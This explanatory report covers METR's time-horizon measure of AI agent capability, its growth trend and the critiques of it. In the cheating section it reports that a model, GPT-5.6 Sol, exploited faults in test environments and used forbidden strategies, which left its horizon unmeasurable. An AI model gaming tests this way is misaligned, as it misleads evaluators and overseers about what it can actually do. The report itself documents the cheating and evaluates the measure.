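| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a GPU | 8 hours |

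The shortest tasks that somebody might pay for as a separate project take about an hour. A program scores every task, so no human has to judge the work.

Kwa and colleagues measured the human times by having professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks. These professionals had about five years of experience on average, and their 800 or so attempts took 2,529 hours in total. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can.

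METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. METR leaves out failed attempts, although people failed almost half the time on HCAST and RE-Bench (286 of 558 attempts succeeded). For 21 tasks, nobody had produced a usable time, so the researchers estimated one.

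### How the curve turns successes into a horizon

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 to o3, and ran each about eight times on every task. They scored each run as a pass or a fail. On tasks with a continuous score, the agent had to reach a human standard to pass. On RE-Bench, for example, that standard was the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Some tasks belong to families of close variants, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of nine, each task counts a third as much as a task with no variants.

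The last step fits a curve to the agent's passes and fails:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and P is one half. The number b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the formula to the results gives h and b.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and b is 0.693. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the difference between the logarithms is 2:

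P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.693 × 2)) = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80%

A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the difference is −2:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.693 × 2)) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

With this value of b, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. They are four to one at 15 minutes, one to one at an hour, and one to four at four hours.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the length of task on which the agent succeeds four times out of five:

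80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386 / b)

In the example, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b between about 0.5 and 0.7.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a human needs for a task is only a rough guide to whether a particular model will fail it.

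The curve also fits the shortest tasks imperfectly. Success rates drop abruptly from the atomic actions, which all take under a minute, to the HCAST tasks, which have more than one step.

### How METR draws the trend

The models' horizons form a roughly straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, which means they grew exponentially. Kwa and colleagues fitted the line and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings, in just over six years.

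The confidence interval comes from repeating the calculation 10,000 times with random samples of the task families, tasks and runs. If a sample contains unusually hard tasks, all the models' horizons fall together and the slope of the line hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the doubling time than in the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) similarly found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

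Even a large error has a fairly small effect on the forecast if it affects all the models equally. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, agents would reach any given task length 3.3 doublings later than the chart implies, a delay of just under two years at 207 days per doubling.

METR also tried a straight line and a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time, but both fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse than the exponential did. It does not use a curve that levels off, because the horizons have shown no sign of slowing, and so tiny differences between measurements would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

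Kwa and colleagues checked whether the growth was limited to tidy tasks. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or a resource can run out. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on the messier and tidier halves. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so this check could not cover work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

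METR also read a sample of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had not worked, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. This supports the idea that agents could finish longer tasks because they recovered better from mistakes as well as making fewer. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, and GPT-4 in 8. The o1 failures were on harder tasks, because o1 had solved more of the easy ones.

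### Horizons of models from 2023 to 2025

METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, under the name Time Horizon 1.1, and measured many of the models again. The table gives both estimates in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
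| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 5 (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 (48–235) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 (59–252) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | – |
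| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. GPT-5's interval, for instance, includes the estimate for Opus 4.5. The growth over the whole period is much larger than the uncertainty, since GPT-4's interval ends at seven minutes and Opus 4.5's begins at almost three hours.

Progress at the 80% level was less impressive by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 50% horizon on the original tasks was almost 11 times as long, roughly double the usual ratio, which corresponds to a b of about 0.4 in the formula. Opus 4.5 sometimes finished much longer tasks than its predecessors did, but it offered very little improvement to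 users who needed an 80% success rate.

### Why the doubling times differ

| Models released | Doubling time in days, original tasks | Doubling time in days, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the second figure in the first row uses their old horizons.

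The estimated growth rate is higher when the trend line starts later. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 5 minutes between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. It then rose 64-fold in the 18 months to Opus 4.5, doubling every three months. A line that begins in 2024 leaves out most of the slow period, which a line that begins in 2019 includes. The fast period coincides with the arrival of o1 and the reasoning models that followed it.

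A short period also contains few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, and they had little confidence in the trend for those years. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year since, well below the 17-fold in the table. With so few models, both the tenfold and 17-fold figures are plausible.

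The choice of tasks explains the difference between the two suites. Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the original tasks and 91-fold on the new ones. Over the 986 days between their releases, that gives

986 / log₂(54) ≈ 171 days, or 986 / log₂(91) ≈ 151 days

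Both calculations use the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

Progress may also be easier on some parts of the scale than on others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

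Frontier models crossed that easy stretch in 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4o at about five minutes in May and o1 at 40 minutes in December. Part of the apparent acceleration that year may therefore come from the tasks. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth in 2025, when the horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 with Opus 4.5, because both figures lie above it. Between those two models, the horizon doubled in less than four months on average.

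### Growth on other software and cyber tasks

Doubling times vary even more between sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect the difference comes from the estimates of how long the repairs take humans. Engineers estimated the time for someone who had already spent a few hours with the code, and their estimates for the easiest repairs were much too short for a newcomer. Weak models can do only the easiest repairs, so the short estimates lower those models' horizons and make the trend line steeper.

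The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, separately tracks the length of cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, that models can complete without help. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026, it reported that newer models were ahead of that trend.

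Doubling every eight months is a 2.8-fold increase a year, slower than any of METR's estimates. METR's tasks include some cybersecurity but are mostly general software and machine learning, where developers had plenty of tests to train models against. The two organisations also use different tasks and different people, so an hour-long task on one scale may not be as hard as an hour-long task on the other. The growth rates are easier to compare, and both organisations saw fast exponential growth that did not slow in early 2026.

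### How models outgrew the tasks in 2026

By the end of 2025, METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizons had taken contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised another 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 had been 4.4 times its estimated horizon, and the additional long tasks reduced that to 2.3 times.

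But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It also moved the tests from its own software to Inspect, a program from the AI Security Institute, which made little difference. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with METR's software and 119 with Inspect.

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 14 and a half hours. On 3 March METR lowered the estimate to about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the fitting program that stops a few lucky results from producing an extreme curve. A penalty that is too strong makes the curve too flat. If a model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake would have inflated the estimates most for the best models.

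Lee gives an interval of five to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the remaining uncertainty was far larger than the correction. METR places a model's horizon between the tasks the model can do and those it cannot. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left very few that could set the upper limit. Its estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

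Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to the Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

Longer tasks are expensive to make because someone has to do them. If METR timed three people on each of ten 100-hour tasks, it would pay for 3,000 hours of skilled work, more than all the human attempts in the 2025 study took. A suite with tasks far longer than 16 hours will therefore rely mostly on estimates of how long people would take.

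Testing a model also takes time, usually at least one to two weeks. METR now runs each model six times on each task, and people check the suspicious runs for cheating. METR skips some models. In August 2026, its chart had no entry for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the highest point on it may not belong to the strongest model.

### The November 2026 update and tasks that need judgement

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills that could speed up AI research. The paper's full title adds that these skills "are getting harder to measure".

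The new round includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that are again estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

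One of these tasks asked models to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second result is easier to interpret because it includes a human score for comparison. Researchers also discard many of their own ideas for tests, so "useful" may be a demanding standard.

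These results show a weakness in the earlier chart. METR chose tasks that a program could score, and reinforcement learning is best suited to the same tasks, so developers were improving their models most on the kind of work that METR measured. A model could have a horizon of 16 hours on such tasks and a much shorter one on work where nobody can quickly check the answer, such as choosing a direction for research.

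OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If each task's length is taken as the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 or 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October.

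The October figure is about a seventh of what Mythos Preview reached on METR's tasks in May. The horizon on OpenAI's tasks still doubled about every five months, so agents were improving quickly at this work from a lower starting point. The calculation is rough because it fits a curve to only two points and relies on OpenAI's own estimates of success and human time.

### The forecast of month-long tasks

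Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to tasks of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because a new employee often starts to be useful after about that long. An agent with a one-month horizon might also have time to learn how a company does its work, which the agents in METR's tests never had to do.

METR's central estimate for the arrival of month-long horizons was mid-2029, and the paper's conclusion gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. If growth instead continued at the 2024–2025 rate, METR thought month-long horizons could arrive in 2027 or even late 2026. The interval accounts only for measurement error, not for changes in the trend, which METR considered the larger source of uncertainty. Training models to act as agents and automating AI research could speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it down.

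The first year of new data favours the faster forecast. By 8 May 2026, 387 days after the release of o3, its 110-minute horizon would have grown to

110 × 2^(387/207) ≈ 400 minutes, or 6.7 hours

on the long-run trend. At the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models, it would have reached 12 hours. The estimate for Mythos Preview was about 16. No single measurement settles the matter, because the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, five hours, is almost exactly where the slower trend would have put the frontier that February.

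*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a METR staff member's similar experience over a shorter period. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record, the staff member wrote down forecasts for the rest of the year. A month later, the forecasts for software engineering already looked "much too conservative".

Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 167 hours takes 3.4 more doublings. Counting from May 2026, that would take until April 2028 at one doubling every 207 days, or until March 2027 at one every 89 days. Even at the slower pace, the horizon would reach 167 hours more than a year before the central estimate of mid-2029, although the 16-hour starting point is at the edge of what METR could measure.

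All these dates are for agents that succeed half the time on well-specified software tasks. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If that ratio held, an agent with a month-long 50% horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about two working days.

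## Disputes over METR's measure: reliability, task times and cheating

Critics have disputed nearly every step of METR's calculation, including the 50% success rate, the choice of people who supplied the task times, the scale and the scoring. METR's own staff have published some of the most useful criticism.

### Is 50% success too low a bar?

Alarmed posts spread on social media when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In his view, the main weakness of generative AI is reliability, and nobody has data on the length of task that agents complete 95% or 99% of the time. Mythos had exceeded the range of METR's tasks only at the 50% success rate, and at 80% the tasks could still measure plenty of further progress.

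METR accepts much of this. Thomas Kwa, who led the original study, wrote for METR in January 2026 that some work is worth handing to an AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. He also explained that METR cannot estimate a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If broken tests made 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

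METR also publishes 80% horizons, but they are less reliable than the 50% ones. Both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so results at one end affect the other. Alexander Barry showed this for METR (2026) by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve.

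Barry also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The gap between the two is therefore probably smaller than METR reports. Marcus's objection is stronger at success rates of 95% and 99%, for which METR has no estimates.

### Ord's half-life model

One way to estimate horizons at higher success rates is to assume a simple pattern of failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

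P = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length in human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. This is the earlier formula for compounding errors, p^n, with minutes in place of steps. To find the length of task that an agent completes with probability P, turn it around:

t = h × log₂(1/P)

An agent with a 60-minute horizon has just over a 1% chance of failing each minute. It succeeds on 80% of 19-minute tasks and 99% of 0.9-minute tasks.

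Ord dropped the constant failure rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution. In terms of the 50% horizon it is

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that they cluster around 0.6 and have changed little as models improved. The figure for people is about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

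The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 60-minute horizon. The last column uses METR's formula with b = 0.693, as in the earlier example.

| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Task length at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
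| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

Ord reports that, on METR's real data, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR's curve fits slightly better, while Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible on general grounds. Since the two curves fit about equally well but differ twentyfold, Marcus is right that the data cannot supply a figure for 99% reliability.

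### Do agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on?

Ord's newer conclusion is also disputed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that a horizon curve compares different tasks of different lengths rather than following an agent through one task, so differences between tasks can look like a falling failure rate.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each task. It completes 84% of the easier one-hour tasks and 6% of the harder ones, or 45% overall. On two-hour tasks it completes 71% and 0.4%, or 36% overall. Someone who saw only the 45% and assumed a constant failure rate would predict 20% for two-hour tasks (45% of 45%). The real figure is higher because nearly all of the successes at two hours come from the easier tasks. The agent therefore appears less likely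 to fail as a task goes on, even though its failure rate is constant on every task.

Zhao proves that when b in METR's formula is below 0.693, the same curve could come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these cases. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task in both of two runs as to complete a two-hour task once. In the example, the agent succeeds in both runs on 36% of one-hour tasks, the same as its success rate on two-hour tasks. If the failure rate fell during a task, the agent would be less likely to complete the one-hour task twice than the two-hour task once.

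Zhao could test this because METR runs each model several times on each task. Succeeding twice on the same task was not clearly harder for any model than a constant failure rate implies. It was easier for all five of the strongest models in METR's original data, which suggests that failure rates rise. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data, the result depends on how METR obtained the task lengths. Nine of the ten strongest models show the pattern when all tasks are included, but none does when the analysis uses only tasks that people were timed on.

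Zhao's test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which METR's data cannot confirm. Even a rising failure rate could mean either that mistakes accumulate or that long tasks are harder per minute. Zhao suggests cutting the same task to several lengths and running each version repeatedly.

Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen also found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one model on one task were either all passes or all failures. If the runs were independent and had the success rates METR's curve predicts, the figure would be about 60%. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that the task length at which a model passes four out of four runs half the time is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the runs were independent, METR's curve with b = 0.693 would make it 5.3 times shorter.

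At its 50% horizon, an agent therefore mostly succeeds on some tasks and almost always fails on others. A user who learns which tasks it can do can get a success rate well above 50%, but rerunning a failed task will seldom help. This weakens Marcus's objection for people who give an agent similar jobs every week, but not for those who give it something new each time.

METR's human testers failed in nearly half of their attempts at its longer tasks. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore measures the length of the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as those testers. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and the post projects that models will match people on tasks of all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027. But Kwa says the testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty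 of the task, so using their success rate as the standard makes the models look better than they are.

### Who supplied the human times

Errors in the human task times affect every time horizon METR calculates. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls METR's method of collecting these times unscientific. METR recruited the software engineers it timed mainly through its employees' professional contacts and had about three successful timings for each task in the HCAST set. Witkin argues that so few people from one network cannot represent software engineers in general.

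He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would get a $200 bonus for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest, while working an extra hour would earn $100. The bonuses outweigh the extra hourly pay only for people with a good chance of being fastest. METR thinks the scheme pushes the recorded times towards the shortest a task could take, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

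The variation in people's times is a better guide to the possible error than arguments about incentives. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates, used where nobody had completed the task, are within a factor of four.

In November 2026 ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The table sets his results beside Barry's.

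| Change to the human times | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Remove random error (Barry) | about 30% lower for frontier models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours (Barry) | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Count failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | 28–47% higher |
| Assume all times are wrong by as much as people differ (ErnestScribbler) | up to 2.3 times higher or lower |

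Random error inflates the best models' horizons because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. Leaving out people's failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would probably take that person longer, but METR does not use the attempt. The corrections for these two errors partly cancel, and neither supports Witkin's claim that we can learn almost nothing from the chart.

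These errors hardly affect doubling times, because most of them shift the horizons of old and new models together, but ErnestScribbler names one possible exception that he could not test. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, who would have finished them unusually fast, and its chart would then understate the growth. If average engineers would need twice as long for the tasks that set Opus 4.5's horizon, its horizon on the newer tasks would be 640 minutes instead of 320. Assuming the times for GPT-4's tasks are right, the doubling time between the two models would then fall from 151 days to 131. He has asked METR for the data to check this.

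The same kind of error matters much more over short periods. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR estimated the lengths of most long tasks without timing anyone, so it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. If those estimates were twice the true lengths, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 160 minutes. The doubling time over the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 would then rise from 3.7 months to 6.4, close to the long-run rate, so the year's apparent acceleration would nearly disappear.

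### Unrealistic tasks

Witkin's other main complaint is that METR's tasks are too tidy. No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks METR should have made that its headline result. Even those tasks are fairly tidy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an average messiness score of 3.2 on METR's 16-point scale, with no task above 8.

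METR replied that progress was similar on messy and tidy tasks. Its study of other fields, including self-driving and computer use, also found roughly similar trends, though METR describes the data for any single benchmark as noisy. Witkin answered in a comment at Transformer that those benchmarks have the same flaws, since people guessed many of the task times and developers tune their models for all of the tests.

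A fixed flaw, such as tasks that are always too neat, can make every horizon too long without creating a trend. Tuning is a more serious worry because developers do more of it each year. Kwa partly agrees, saying that any task a program can score can also be used for training. He says it would be hard for METR to avoid overestimating real-world performance, because it would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do.

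### Is every doubling the same size?

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the scale itself. They analysed 228 tasks and 26 models with item-response theory, which educational testers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. In its simplest form, their version is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve that can bend where the data require it. Their versions predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a METR-style straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried.

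The spline is close to straight except for a nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, the easy range that frontier models crossed in 2024. The correction mainly affects GPT-4-era models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and it moves some of their estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

A steady doubling of the time horizon need not mean steady progress, because some doublings are much easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted α, the ability score, which does not depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, α matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the pair's corrected horizons did. METR's chart thus seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. A steady rise in α means that a model's odds of success on any given task are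 multiplied by the same factor each year. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

Their result is a bigger problem for forecasts, because the tasks they analysed stop at 30 hours and their curve cannot show whether difficulty rises slowly or steeply beyond that. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four growth models that fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts. Kwa gives an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing its model's assumption about how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

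Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in other work. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and models' success at them, although better-paid jobs should generally take longer. Kwa says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

### Cheating and memorised answers

In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended.

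| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon, hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | – |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The usual rule may be too harsh, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes the data for several informative long tasks, and it overstates the model's ability if the model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot otherwise do. The remaining data constrain the estimate so little that its upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

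From Sol's other test scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. The 11.3-hour figure fits that judgement, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that it is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.)

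METR's scores therefore depend on how well its staff detect cheating. If models cheat more often over time and some of it goes unnoticed, the trend will look too steep. METR adds that how often a model cheats can depend on the wording of the task and the scaffold's instructions.

A model can also pass a task because it has seen the answer in training. Witkin reports that about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, though he could not establish exactly how many of those METR used. Barry tested for this effect by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks in the newer suite whose text and solutions are both public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, which is strong evidence that memorised answers do not explain the trend.

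The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven. This was mainly because the excluded tasks included all five long machine-learning research problems, and Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. METR judged those successes legitimate. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry's explanation is that a handful of tasks can greatly change a top model's horizon.

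### Direction, rate and absolute level

None of the objections overturns the upward trend. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, five hours, is more than 80 times GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the re-analyses found no error nearly that large.

The long-run growth rate holds up for the kind of task METR uses. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, depending on the starting year, and errors in the human completion times barely change that rate over six years. The claim that growth sped up in 2025 is weaker, because it depends on a few models and on long tasks that very few people have been timed doing.

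The absolute length of the time horizons is the least certain part of METR's measure. Barry's estimate for Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to five hours and 20 minutes when it uses only private tasks and corrects for noisy human times. At the growth rate since 2023, the difference equals about five months of progress, which matters less to a forecaster than to a manager deciding which jobs to hand over to agents. The manager also has to allow for work that is messier than METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons in OpenAI's and Google's internal data are much shorter than METR's chart implies.

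## How agents do in real software and research work

METR's time horizons describe agents that work alone on self-contained tasks. In the first half of 2025, METR also tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster at their ordinary work, and found that the programmers took longer with the tools.

### METR's trial of 16 developers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The contributors had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the contributors $150 an hour.

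Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. On 136 tasks, they could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110, they could not use generative AI. The tasks took about two hours each.

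Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, and both counts rise if a tool writes wordier code or a developer splits one job into two. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing the list of jobs before the coin flip and then measuring time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

| Effect of AI on the time a job takes | Change |
|---|---|
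| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

At that rate, a job that takes two hours without AI takes about two hours and 23 minutes with it. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the jobs randomly assigned to the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' forecasts.

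The developers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take long (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6). They misjudged AI in particular, and weeks of using it did not correct this.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it did not help. They knew their own code so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complex, they depended on unwritten knowledge, and the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output, compared with 4% waiting for it.

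Lack of practice with Cursor does not seem to be the cause, since developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Several months of practice could still make a difference.

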